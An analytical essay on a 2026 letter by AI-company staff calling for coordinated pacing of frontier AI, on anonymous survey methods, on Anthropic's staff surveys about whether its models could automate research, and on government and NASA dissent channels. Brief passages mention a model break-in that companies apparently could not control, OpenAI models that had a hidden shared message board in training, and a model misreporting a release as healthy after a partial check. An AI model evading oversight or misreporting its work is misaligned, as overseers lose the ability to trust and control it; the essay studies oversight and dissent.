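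The break-in can't have been the letter's only cause. In June, Anthropic had already called for a way to coordinate a pause internationally, and its statement supporting the letter referred to that earlier work. The break-in could have encouraged some people to sign by giving them new evidence that companies couldn't fully control their models. It could also have given people who were already worried a respectable occasion to say so, because colleagues are less likely to call a fear far-fetched a week after something similar has happened.

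The comments suggest that the break-in was a contributing cause. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign". Most of the other commenters on launch day didn't mention the break-in and wrote about competition, the speed of progress or AI systems that do AI research.

Any signatures prompted by the break-in show how seriously people in the field took it. They aren't separate evidence of danger, because these signers were all reacting to one event.

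### Who withheld their names, and where

The launch-day copy gives an employer for every signer, including the anonymous ones, so readers can work out what share of each company's signers withheld their names. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask estimated how much of each company's staff had signed. His estimates, which Mowshowitz reprinted, are in the final column and use slightly later totals.

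| Employer | Signers on launch day | Anonymous | Share anonymous | Estimated share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% | no estimate |

Anthropic's 24% is the most surprising of these figures. Its chief executive had signed the letter and the company publicly supported it, so fear of a manager is unlikely to explain why 128 people there withheld their names. Some may have worried about strangers online, a future employer or the US government, and others may just dislike having their names on the internet.

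Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter, so they provide a rough baseline for how many signers withhold their names. At the rates seen at those two companies, between 34 and 46 of Google's signers would have been anonymous, but 67 were. Some of them may have thought that signing by name was riskier at Google. They may have remembered the firing of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, which Platformer mentioned in its account of the 2024 letter. Google's signers may also differ in age, nationality or seniority.

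A low anonymous share is harder to interpret. Meta's 18% might mean that its staff felt safe, or that many were too afraid to trust the organizers with their names, so that only bold people who were happy to be named signed. Meta also had so few signers that chance could easily have moved its figure by ten percentage points.

### One in ten, or one in thirty

Trask took his staff totals from LinkedIn, a networking site where people list their own employers. The totals were 5,567 for Anthropic, 10,473 for OpenAI and 10,219 for Google DeepMind. People who have left may not have updated their profiles, contractors may list themselves as staff, and some employees have no profile. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees, its signing rate would be 7% instead of 3.3%.

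The figure for Google has a more serious flaw. Trask counted signers from the whole company but seems to have divided by the number of staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The list labels nearly all of Google's signers "Google", and they include a security executive from its cloud business. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so less than 0.2% of them had signed. The rate among DeepMind staff alone could be almost anything up to 1.9%, if the LinkedIn total is right.

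Trask got his numerators by searching the website for each company's name. This method can count someone twice if the name is also in their job title, but that matters less here because his totals are close to those in the launch-day copy.

Anthropic probably does rank above OpenAI. If Anthropic's employee count is correct, the two rates would be equal only if OpenAI had about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of the LinkedIn figure.

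The letter shows that people at rival companies agreed, including many of the most senior scientists, but a total of 4% is too small to show that most of their colleagues did. Some people claimed more than that. Nanda was glad that "this is consensus across labs", and Tyler Johnston, founder of an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus".

A small share of signers doesn't show that most colleagues disagreed. About nine in ten Anthropic employees hadn't signed a letter that their chief executive had signed. Most of them can't have been afraid of offending him by signing, so many must have missed the letter, been too busy, disliked petitions or disagreed with it. Since so many people didn't sign even where it was safe, the 98% who didn't sign at Google aren't good evidence of opposition there.

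### When the chief executive has signed

Anthropic said that it supported the petition and that Amodei and several cofounders had signed. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to "pace the rate of AI advancement". Employees of either company who signed were publicly agreeing with management. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI began his comment with the company's position, then said he strongly agreed. He may well have held that view for years, but his signature can't show whether he would have signed against the company's wishes.

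At Meta, signing meant disagreeing with the chief executive. On the day of the launch, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", The Next Web reported. Meta had just backed a letter in favor of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A signature from a Meta engineer is therefore better evidence of conviction than one from an Anthropic engineer. Meta's engineers weren't alone in disagreeing with Zuckerberg, though, because the company's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and a vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, had signed too.

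Signing was the safe choice at Anthropic, but there is little evidence that refusing was dangerous. Nine in ten people hadn't signed, so a missing name revealed almost nothing about a person. The list grew by only 17% between launch day and 2 August, after both companies had endorsed it. If employees had thought they needed to sign to prove their loyalty, many more would have signed that week. There may still have been pressure in small groups such as safety teams, where most colleagues had probably signed and a missing name was easier to notice.

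Some comments were more critical than what people usually write to please an employer. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company "is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's attempt to build machines smarter than people "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

Critics had accused the signers of exaggerating their products' power or seeking rules that would hurt competitors. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer listed under Google, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. His word is reasonable evidence about the signers he knew but weaker evidence about executives, who can sincerely fear the technology and also prefer a rule that binds their rivals. Steven Sinofsky,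 a former Microsoft executive, thought that signers who ran AI companies "could just stop". They would reply that stopping alone only lets competitors overtake them, and that the letter was a request for help with that problem.

Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and by then part of SpaceX, was the one major company conspicuously missing from the letter. Its staff may have disagreed with the letter or thought signing was too risky, or the organizers may have had no contacts there.

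### Breadth and numbers

Mowshowitz thought the wording was about as strong as it could be without losing important signers. He credited three choices with allowing people who disagreed about nearly everything else to sign. The organizers asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, wrote "pace" where others had written "pause" or "stop", and left out the full scale of the danger that some signers feared.

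The signers disagreed about slowing AI development. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Song called pacing "heavy-handed" and said "we may never need it". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, while David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Lauren Deason of Meta supported international cooperation but thought the letter's central phrase needed much more clarity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause", which may be true of most signers but clearly isn't true of all.

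Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, went through the letter clause by clause. It opens with the statement that a better future through AI "is not guaranteed". Soares thought this was a strange way to describe a dispute among experts over whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2% to 20% or above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

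Soares most harshly criticized the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought treated AI as a good thing that needed only a little extra care. Of the letter's three reasons for buying time, he considered the need to "address emerging risks" the strongest, but he thought it could be read in two ways. A politician might think of models that break into other companies' systems, while a signer might mean machines that copy themselves, improve themselves and eventually crowd out humanity. Both can approve of the sentence without the politician learning what the signer fears. Soares wanted the letter to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

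Mowshowitz agreed that this version was better and that the ambiguity was deliberate. But he thought the letter would have lost many signers if it had used the word "stop", and he supported the organizers' choice. Soares was glad the statement existed and called it progress.

Suppose that 60 of a company's 1,000 employees want AI development to slow down now, and another 240 only want the tools for slowing it to be ready. A letter demanding a slowdown can get at most 60 sincere signatures, while a letter asking for the tools can get 300. The longer list will impress more politicians, but readers can't tell how many signers want a slowdown now. Opponents may assume only a few do, and supporters may assume hundreds do.

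Mowshowitz read more into the list than the text supports. He wrote that many employees were "terrified of what might happen next", and asked readers to believe that even if they believed nothing else. Some signers' comments support this, but Hadfield's and Song's don't, and more than nine in ten signers left no comment. Soares complained that a broad text can hide how frightened some signers are, but it can also make cautious signers look frightened.

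Organizers could reduce the problem by adding optional boxes below a broad statement. A signer could tick one to say that development should slow now, and another to say that the risk includes human extinction. Readers would then see how many people signed the statement and how many ticked each box. But they would also see which boxes each signer left unticked, so signers might feel pressure to tick a box or to leave it blank. Publishing only the totals for each box would avoid most of that pressure.

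A letter can give a grave warning and still attract many important signers. In 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A commenter on the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction* thought that such a simple text made it easier to build a broad coalition. The statement was explicit about the danger but asked for no particular policy, whereas the 2026 letter made a fairly specific request and was vague about the danger. Signers may accept either strong language about a risk or a definite request more readily than both together.

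Readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether a list like this would influence a government. One thought that staff letters work when they pressure management, as in November 2023, and that this one would fail because US policy firmly opposed ceding control of important decisions to international bodies. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that policymakers know they can't judge the subject themselves, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

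### From preparing to slowing down

In August Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had for months been in training with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company had noticed only after the Hugging Face break-in. Many people became far more alarmed as a result. Those who had signed in July did so before learning this, so their signatures don't measure how worried they were by the end of the summer.

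On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on AI safety called on the leading laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing. Their letter, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), put the responsibility on the companies. In his July comment, John Schulman had similarly hoped that laboratories would start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

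Amodei then published an essay urging companies to slow the pace of development, because models were advancing faster than safeguards. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers had backed him by 14 September, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. In less than two months, executives had gone from supporting tools for a possible slowdown to supporting a slowdown. The July letter may have helped by showing them how many people at rival companies shared the concern. But the disclosures about OpenAI's models came in the same weeks, and Altman had already been discussing the need for pacing with White House officials, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed.

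On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, and Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

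Some of the July signers had already raised antitrust rules as a difficulty. Stephanie Chan of Google listed them among the obstacles to coordination, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned them when he announced that he had signed. The July letter carries less legal risk than the September statements, because American courts generally protect joint requests to the government, even from competitors. Company lawyers may still prefer to keep executives' names off the next letter. Employees would then have less reason to think that management approves of signing, and fewer would probably sign.

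## What anonymous surveys can recover

An employee who won't contradict her manager in a meeting may still tell the truth in an anonymous survey. Some of the best evidence that exposure changes what experts say comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Until 1993 most of its members thought staff erased the tapes of their meetings after writing the minutes. That autumn they learned transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after five years.

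Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members disagreed aloud with the chairman, Alan Greenspan, less often once they knew that the public would read their words. Other economists later used software to sort the transcripts by topic, and compared newer members, who still had reputations to make, with longer-serving ones. After 1993 the newer members came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures when the committee reviewed the economy. But when the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, they asked fewer questions and sounded more like Greenspan.

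Both studies found more conformity, but they differ on the overall effect of publication. Meade and Stasavage looked for harm and measured dissent. The later researchers also measured preparation, and concluded that its benefits outweighed the conformity because newer members' contributions had more influence on the rest of the discussion. Transcripts can't capture arguments that members settled privately beforehand, so some of the missing dissent may just have been voiced in private.

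An engineer whose name will appear in the record may check her test results more carefully but be less willing to say that a launch should wait. An anonymous survey lets her give her verdict without attaching her name to it.

### Anonymous or only confidential

A survey is anonymous if nobody can connect an answer with a person, and confidential if somebody can but promises not to tell. If a company emails each employee a personal link, its survey is confidential at best, even if the invitation calls it anonymous. The verified anonymous signatures on the AI letters were also confidential in this sense.

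Leaving names off a survey doesn't protect people in a small company. Suppose a firm of 200 asks employees to mark their team, grade and length of service, with ten, four and five options respectively. That makes 10 × 4 × 5 = 200 combinations, or one per employee on average. If employees were distributed among them at random, about 74 would be the only person in their combination. A form marked "safety team, senior, under one year" may therefore identify the person who filled it in.

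Dropping the question about length of service leaves 40 combinations, with five people in each on average. The firm could also report results only for groups of ten or more, but readers can sometimes still work out an individual's answer by subtraction. If one table shows that 9 of the 12 people on the safety team are worried and another shows that 8 of its 11 non-managers are, the team's manager must be worried too. And if all 12 say they have kept quiet about a danger, anyone who reads the table knows how each of them answered.

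### Hiding one answer among many

In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, a way to protect people even from whoever runs the survey. In a simple version, each employee gets a question, such as whether she has ever kept quiet about a safety problem for fear of the consequences. She then tosses a coin where nobody else can see it. If it lands heads, she answers "yes" regardless of the truth, and if it lands tails, she answers honestly.

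Suppose 1,000 employees of a large company take part and 625 say yes. About 500 of them tossed heads and had to. The other 125 came from the roughly 500 who answered honestly, so about 25% of the staff have kept quiet:

estimated share = 2 × (share answering yes) − 1 = 2 × 0.625 − 1 = 0.25

A "yes" doesn't prove that the person who gave it has kept quiet, but by Bayes' rule it raises the chance from 25% to 40%. The method also relies on people who toss heads to answer "yes" as instructed, which may feel like making a false confession. If a tenth of them said "no" instead, there would be 575 yeses and the estimate would fall from 25% to 15%.

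In a list experiment, a method researchers used to measure Vladimir Putin's popularity, the organizers randomly divide the staff in two. One half sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work". The other half sees the same four plus "I have kept quiet about a safety problem". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.80 and 2.05, the difference of 0.25 means about 25% have kept quiet, because random assignment should make the two halves otherwise alike.

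Both techniques need many more respondents than a direct question does. The figures below assume that 25% of staff have kept quiet, that everyone answers as instructed, and that the counts in the list experiment have a standard deviation of 1. The margins of error are at the 95% confidence level. The first two columns of figures describe random samples from a very large workforce.

| Method | Margin with 1,000 respondents | Respondents needed for a margin of ±5 points | Margin in a firm of 200 where everyone answers |
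|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±2.7 points | about 290 | none |
| Randomized response | ±6 points | about 1,440 | ±12 points |
| List experiment | ±12 points | about 6,150 | ±28 points |

In the firm of 200, the list experiment has only 100 people in each half. By chance, one half may have more cyclists, and that difference can be larger than the one the organizers are trying to measure. With a true figure of 25%, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from −3% to 53%. The organizers could halve the margin of error by choosing harmless statements that give nearly everyone the same count. But if almost everyone's count is two, an employee who answers "three" has more or less revealed that the sensitive statement applies to them.

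A less demanding technique, which the researchers in Riyadh used, is to ask people for their own view and then ask them to guess how many others hold it. A large gap between the average guess and the share who report holding the view can reveal pluralistic ignorance. The second question requires no additional respondents, and the average guess is quite precise even in a small sample. With 50 respondents and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points among their guesses, the average guess has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, compared with up to 14 for the share who hold the view themselves.

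This technique doesn't hide an employee's own answer, so a gap may also come from people understating their own worries. The organizers would need one of the more protective techniques to check, but in a small firm those are too imprecise to show whether this is happening.

### Boeing asks its certifiers about pressure

The Federal Aviation Administration lets some of Boeing's employees approve parts of aircraft on its behalf. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed these employees about pressure from managers, and 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure". The New Daily (2020) reported this figure from the findings of the House transportation committee's investigation into two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Committee members DeFazio and Larsen wrote in a letter to colleagues that 29% of respondents were concerned about what would happen if they reported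 such pressure.

Boeing's presentation of the results also showed that more than 80% of respondents were confident that procedures existed to deal with excessive pressure, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted on an aviation forum as *From WSJ*. If the figures for confidence and fear describe the same respondents, at least 9% were confident that the procedures existed and also feared the consequences of reporting. The FAA had separately interviewed dozens of representatives and found the process for reporting pressure "well understood". Like those interviews, a survey that asked only about procedures would have missed the fear.

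Boeing apparently prepared the presentation for the representatives and for project administrators across its airliner programs, so people who had felt pressured could learn that they weren't alone. But the company did not include the survey in the documents it formally gave Congress. Investigators got it from an individual, Bloomberg reported. The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about potential undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020). By the first letter, both crashes had happened and the survey was more than two years old.

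The survey shows that Boeing had evidence of a problem among its certifiers nearly two years before the first 737 Max crash. Because it covered employees working on a range of airliners, it can't show that pressure led anyone to approve the Max's faulty flight-control software.

Boeing surveyed about 2,100 workers in May 2024, four months after a panel blew off a 737 Max in flight. Fewer than half of frontline manufacturing staff said schedule pressure didn't cause their team to lower its standards, according to Gulf News' *May survey results were released in a memo ahead of a hearing*. Some of the others may have been neutral or unsure, so we can't conclude that more than half said it did. This survey and the earlier one asked different employees different questions, so comparing them can't show whether pressure at Boeing had grown.

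### Sixteen employees and one AI model

Anthropic has used staff surveys to help assess how dangerous its models might be. It publishes a system card with each major model, describing what the model can do and how the company tested it. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 had a section on an internal survey. In February 2026, an internal survey became the main evidence for one safety decision about Claude Opus 4.6.

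Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could do the entire job of one of its entry-level researchers. If it could, the company's rules required a documented case that the risks from the model pursuing the wrong goals were acceptable. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule out that ability, so the decision rested "primarily" on a survey of staff, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

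Sixteen technical employees answered the survey, which asked whether better tools and supporting software would make the model a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. The card reported that 0 of 16 believed the model met the threshold.

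The survey can't have been anonymous to the people running it, because they knew whom to contact. They had a reasonable motive, since several of the five people they contacted had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with help. But correcting mistakes in only one direction biases a total even if every correction is right. If two of the eleven had also misread the question, nobody would have found out.

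METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Its most serious objection was to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. The survey's opening line also told people that it was one of the main inputs for the decision, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage people to understate what the model could do.

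One of the five never answered directly, even after the follow-up, so Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a "no". METR expected the company to correct this. From the summaries it saw, METR had no reason to believe that the follow-ups had strongly pressured anyone, but it warned that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a similar worry from researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure".

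Sixteen people is also a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random and all had said no, as many as 17% of technical staff could have disagreed. If the original five answers are accepted as given, the range would be 11% to 59%. The sample wasn't random, because Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles after earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users of its models. That was a sensible change, since heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use a model know less about what it can do.

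METR also doubted that employees can judge AI's effect on their own work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Anonymity can't correct this kind of mistake, because people who make it already believe what they report.

METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based that conclusion on its own tests and on months of public use. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but didn't.

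### After the sixteen

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as had happened before, but this time it didn't talk to them, so the original answers stood.

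The company said the results were consistent with the model not being a replacement. Zvi objected that this was the wrong test, and a commenter explained more clearly that the results should also be inconsistent with the model being a replacement. By Bayes' rule, if a model that had reached the threshold would be just as likely to get about five worried answers out of 18 as one that had not, the survey should not change anyone's estimate.

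The survey mattered less by then because Anthropic had changed its threshold to one concerning models that could replace all of its researchers and engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress. The company relied mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy and drew partly on conversations with employees. Staff have less protection in a conversation with a senior official than on a survey form, and outsiders can't count the answers.

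Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reported no survey of this kind in its assessment of AI research. It cited the company's daily experience with the model as the most important evidence, along with largely unpublished measures of research speed. It also described failures from a sample of 886 everyday uses. In one, the model reported that a new software release was healthy after checking for only one type of error. Readers can judge such a failure for themselves, which they can't do when a colleague just says "unlikely". But the company chose which failures to print, and a model that makes careless mistakes may still be able to do dangerous work.

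Anthropic could survey more people about risk. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company polled 130 employees in March 2026 about how much AI had increased their productivity. Anthropic also compared answers from an August 2025 staff survey with 200,000 records of employees using its coding tool. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option for chances below 1% or a space to write any percentage. Anthropic could also ask an outside organization to collect the answers and question a random selection of respondents on both sides, then publish the totals from before and after the questioning.

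All these surveys asked what models can do or how much they help. An employee who thinks a model can't replace a researcher may still believe the company is taking too much risk, and none of the questions would have revealed that. AE Studio's 2024 survey came closer to asking about such views, but it covered a whole field rather than one company.

### Problems that remain with a well-designed survey

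Employees usually can't check a promise of anonymity. Someone who gets an email saying "you have not yet completed the anonymous survey" knows that somebody is keeping track. With randomized response, the employee doesn't have to trust such a promise, because only she sees the coin flip that helps determine her answer. In a small firm, though, this method leaves a margin of error of 12 points.

People who distrust the promise of anonymity may not answer. Suppose an outside pollster asks a random 400 of an AI company's 5,000 employees whether the company is moving too fast. Only 160 reply, and 96 of them, or 60%, say yes. The usual margin of error is just under 8 points, but depending on what the other 240 think, the true figure among the 400 could be from 24% to 84%. Anonymous reporting lines have a similar weakness, since a month without calls may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody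 dared to call.

Anonymity also doesn't remove people's financial interests. An engineer whose shares would lose half their value if a product were delayed may sincerely conclude that the product is safe, and say so even in a secret ballot. The survey would record her opinion correctly, but an outsider judging the danger should give it less weight. Comparing employees who own many shares with those who own few would help, if both groups are large enough to keep their members anonymous.

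Managers can also read an honest result and do nothing about it, or keep it from anyone who might object. Before the survey opens, they could promise to show every total to all staff within a month and to say in writing what they will change. Employees could then at least tell whether managers had kept their word. Congress received Boeing's 39% figure about three years after the survey, and only because somebody decided to hand it over.

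## Official channels for dissent in government, spaceflight and nuclear power

Managers can learn from a survey how many employees are worried about a risk, but rarely why, and nobody has to respond to those worries. A dissent channel is an official route for disagreeing with a decision outside the normal chain of command. Employees who use it explain their reasons in writing, usually under their own names, and a senior official has to deal with them.

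The table compares two American channels. The State Department's Dissent Channel is for disagreements about foreign policy. The Differing Professional Opinion program at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, covers technical, legal and policy questions. The first column is based on *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the State Department's staff manual.

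| | State Department | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | American employees, but not contractors or retirees | Employees and contractors |
| Who receives it | The Secretary of State and a few other senior officials | A review panel, then a senior manager |
| What the author gets | A full reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days | A decision with reasons, normally within 120 days |
| Who sees the record | Only officials the rules name or approve | The public, if the author agrees |
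| What protects the author | A ban on reprisals | A ban on retaliation |

*Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels at six federal agencies by the watchdog group POGO, distinguishes channels that are only for reporting a disagreement from those that are also for resolving it. The State Department must reply to an employee who files a dissent but doesn't have to decide who is right, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must reach a decision.

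Neither channel hides the author from the people running it. The State Department's sample message begins with the writer's name and post. Officials who reveal an author's name face discipline, and the rules forbid counting a message against its author in a performance review. But the readers include the people whose policy the author is criticizing, and no rule can stop one of them from quietly preferring someone else for the next good posting.

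### A channel that began with a petition

In 1970 a group of diplomats signed a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers opposing the American invasion of Cambodia. The letter leaked to the press while they were collecting more names. President Richard Nixon called an under secretary in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire the signers, but they kept their jobs. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, put the number of signers at more than 50, while The Foreign Service Journal's *The Dissent Channel* (2011) puts it at 20.

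In February 1971 the State Department told its officers that they were free to submit dissenting statements. Two months later Archer Blood, the American consul in Dhaka, let his staff send a telegram protesting US policy while Pakistan's army was killing civilians in what is now Bangladesh. Nixon kept the policy, and his administration pressed Secretary of State William Rogers to move Blood back to Washington.

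Instructions issued that November emphasized keeping dissent "in-house", at least at first. The New York Times soon suggested that the real purpose was to curb leaks, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *dissent in the foreign service*. The chair of the Open Forum, a group of younger officers who promoted new ideas, objected that nobody had to act on a message. In April 1972 the department made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for distributing and answering the messages.

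Diplomats sent an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. The department had about 25,000 American employees in 2017, so at that size nine messages a year is about one for every 2,800 people. Employees who sent no message may still have disagreed with the policy. Under the rules, employees should try ordinary routes first, and Berndt and Holzer point out that most dissent happens in everyday memos and meetings.

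### Twenty-three names or a thousand

On 13 July 2021, 23 Americans at the embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after US troops left. They urged the department to begin evacuation flights by 1 August. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August. The signers could see things in Kabul that officials in Washington couldn't, so their warning was valuable even if nobody else in the department agreed with it.

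In January 2017, nearly 1,000 State Department employees signed a message against President Donald Trump's first travel ban, which barred people from seven mostly Muslim countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), staff crowdsourced the signatures online, which made the message hard to keep confidential. The message leaked, as the Cambodia letter had.

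The Secretary could learn from the number of signatures that roughly 4% of his American staff objected strongly enough to sign, about the same share as signed the AI letter of July 2026. He could learn almost nothing about visas or terrorism from the thousandth signature. A visa officer in one of the seven countries might have known a great deal about how well the department already screened applicants, but a text that a thousand people will sign can include little of what only she knows.

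The number of signers gave them some protection. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, responded with what The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel* called a "thinly veiled threat" to the officials who drafted the memo, but punishing all thousand signers would have left embassies short of staff. Signers could also discover how many colleagues agreed with them. A confidential message can't correct pluralistic ignorance, because colleagues aren't supposed to know it exists.

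*The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*, published by the diplomats' professional association, AFSA, describes the Dissent Channel's intended user as an individual employee engaged with an issue. Mass signing of the travel-ban memo in 2017 turned the channel into something close to a petition. Berndt and Holzer warn that leaks can make the channel a political weapon, and a specialist with a delicate concern may not use it if she expects her warning to leak to the press. Still, the Kabul message came four years later, so the memo evidently hadn't deterred every specialist.

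### The channel since 2025

In March 2025 more than 700 people signed a message opposing the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable* reported that some signed anonymously and that a copy reached the press while organizers were still collecting names. This made the message a petition from the start, although only ten people wrote it. The Foreign Service Journal's *Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent* (2026) named the ten when they won an award.

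One of them, Andrea Capellán, said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had publicly denied that the message existed. The Foreign Service Journal credits the message with prompting inquiries from Congress. The administration dismantled USAID anyway. Another author, Eric Burkett, was proud of having objected "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been".

The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), a manual chapter revised that April, still officially allows staff to use the channel "without fear of pressure or penalty". But in April 2025 the department marked the manual's section on the Open Forum, which is supposed to monitor the channel, as under review. New employees no longer learn in orientation training that the channel exists, according to a New York Times report summarized in AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*.

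Diplomats also have reason to doubt the promise. In July 2025 the department laid off more than 200 members of the Foreign Service in one day (Axios, *Dangerously low*, 2025). Of the more than 2,100 diplomats AFSA surveyed that year, 98% reported low morale (Kelemen, *Survey finds low morale among U.S. diplomats after sweeping job cuts*, 2025). That figure may be too high for the whole service, because AFSA had just lost its bargaining rights and unhappy diplomats were probably more likely to answer. Low morale also isn't the same as fear of dissenting, but respondents to AFSA's next survey described a workplace of fear and betrayal (Raw Story, *Trump shredded by disgruntled diplomats for culture of 'fear, betrayal and dehumanization'*, 2026). The department replied in 2025 that Rubio values "candid insights".

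### Challenger and Columbia

Engineers often have only hours to object to a launch. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, told NASA by teleconference that rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold. Thiokol recommended against launching Challenger with the seals below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was far colder.

The NASA managers responsible for the boosters challenged the evidence, and Thiokol asked to leave the call for a few minutes. During the break a senior executive told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site refused to sign the approval, so a vice president in Utah signed it. A seal failed the next morning, and all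 seven astronauts died.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that the officials who made the final decision hadn't known about Thiokol's original recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. The booster managers had heard the objections but didn't pass them on. The engineers had voiced their views rather than hiding them, but their managers replaced an open disagreement with one signed approval, which gave the launch officials no reason to ask about objections.

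In January 2003, a piece of foam from the external fuel tank struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing from military cameras, but managers stopped the requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email warning of grave hazards but never sent it to the managers. The shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts aboard. The accident board criticized managers for expecting engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe instead of demanding proof that it was safe.

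The board recommended giving technical authority to people who weren't responsible for cost and schedule. NASA also wrote formal dissent into its management rules. An employee who disagrees can either accept and support the decision or ask for a formal dissent, which managers one level up must hear and settle.

### Two votes against a launch

In June 2006 NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121. They were worried about the ice-frost ramps, pieces of foam that covered metal fittings on the fuel tank. Ramp foam had come off before, and a large piece could damage the shuttle so badly that it couldn't land, according to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006).

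Both men signed the certificate of flight readiness, but first crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because NASA might lose the vehicle, but that he wouldn't appeal. One engineering group had also written that a "catastrophic outcome could easily happen in the life of the program", according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

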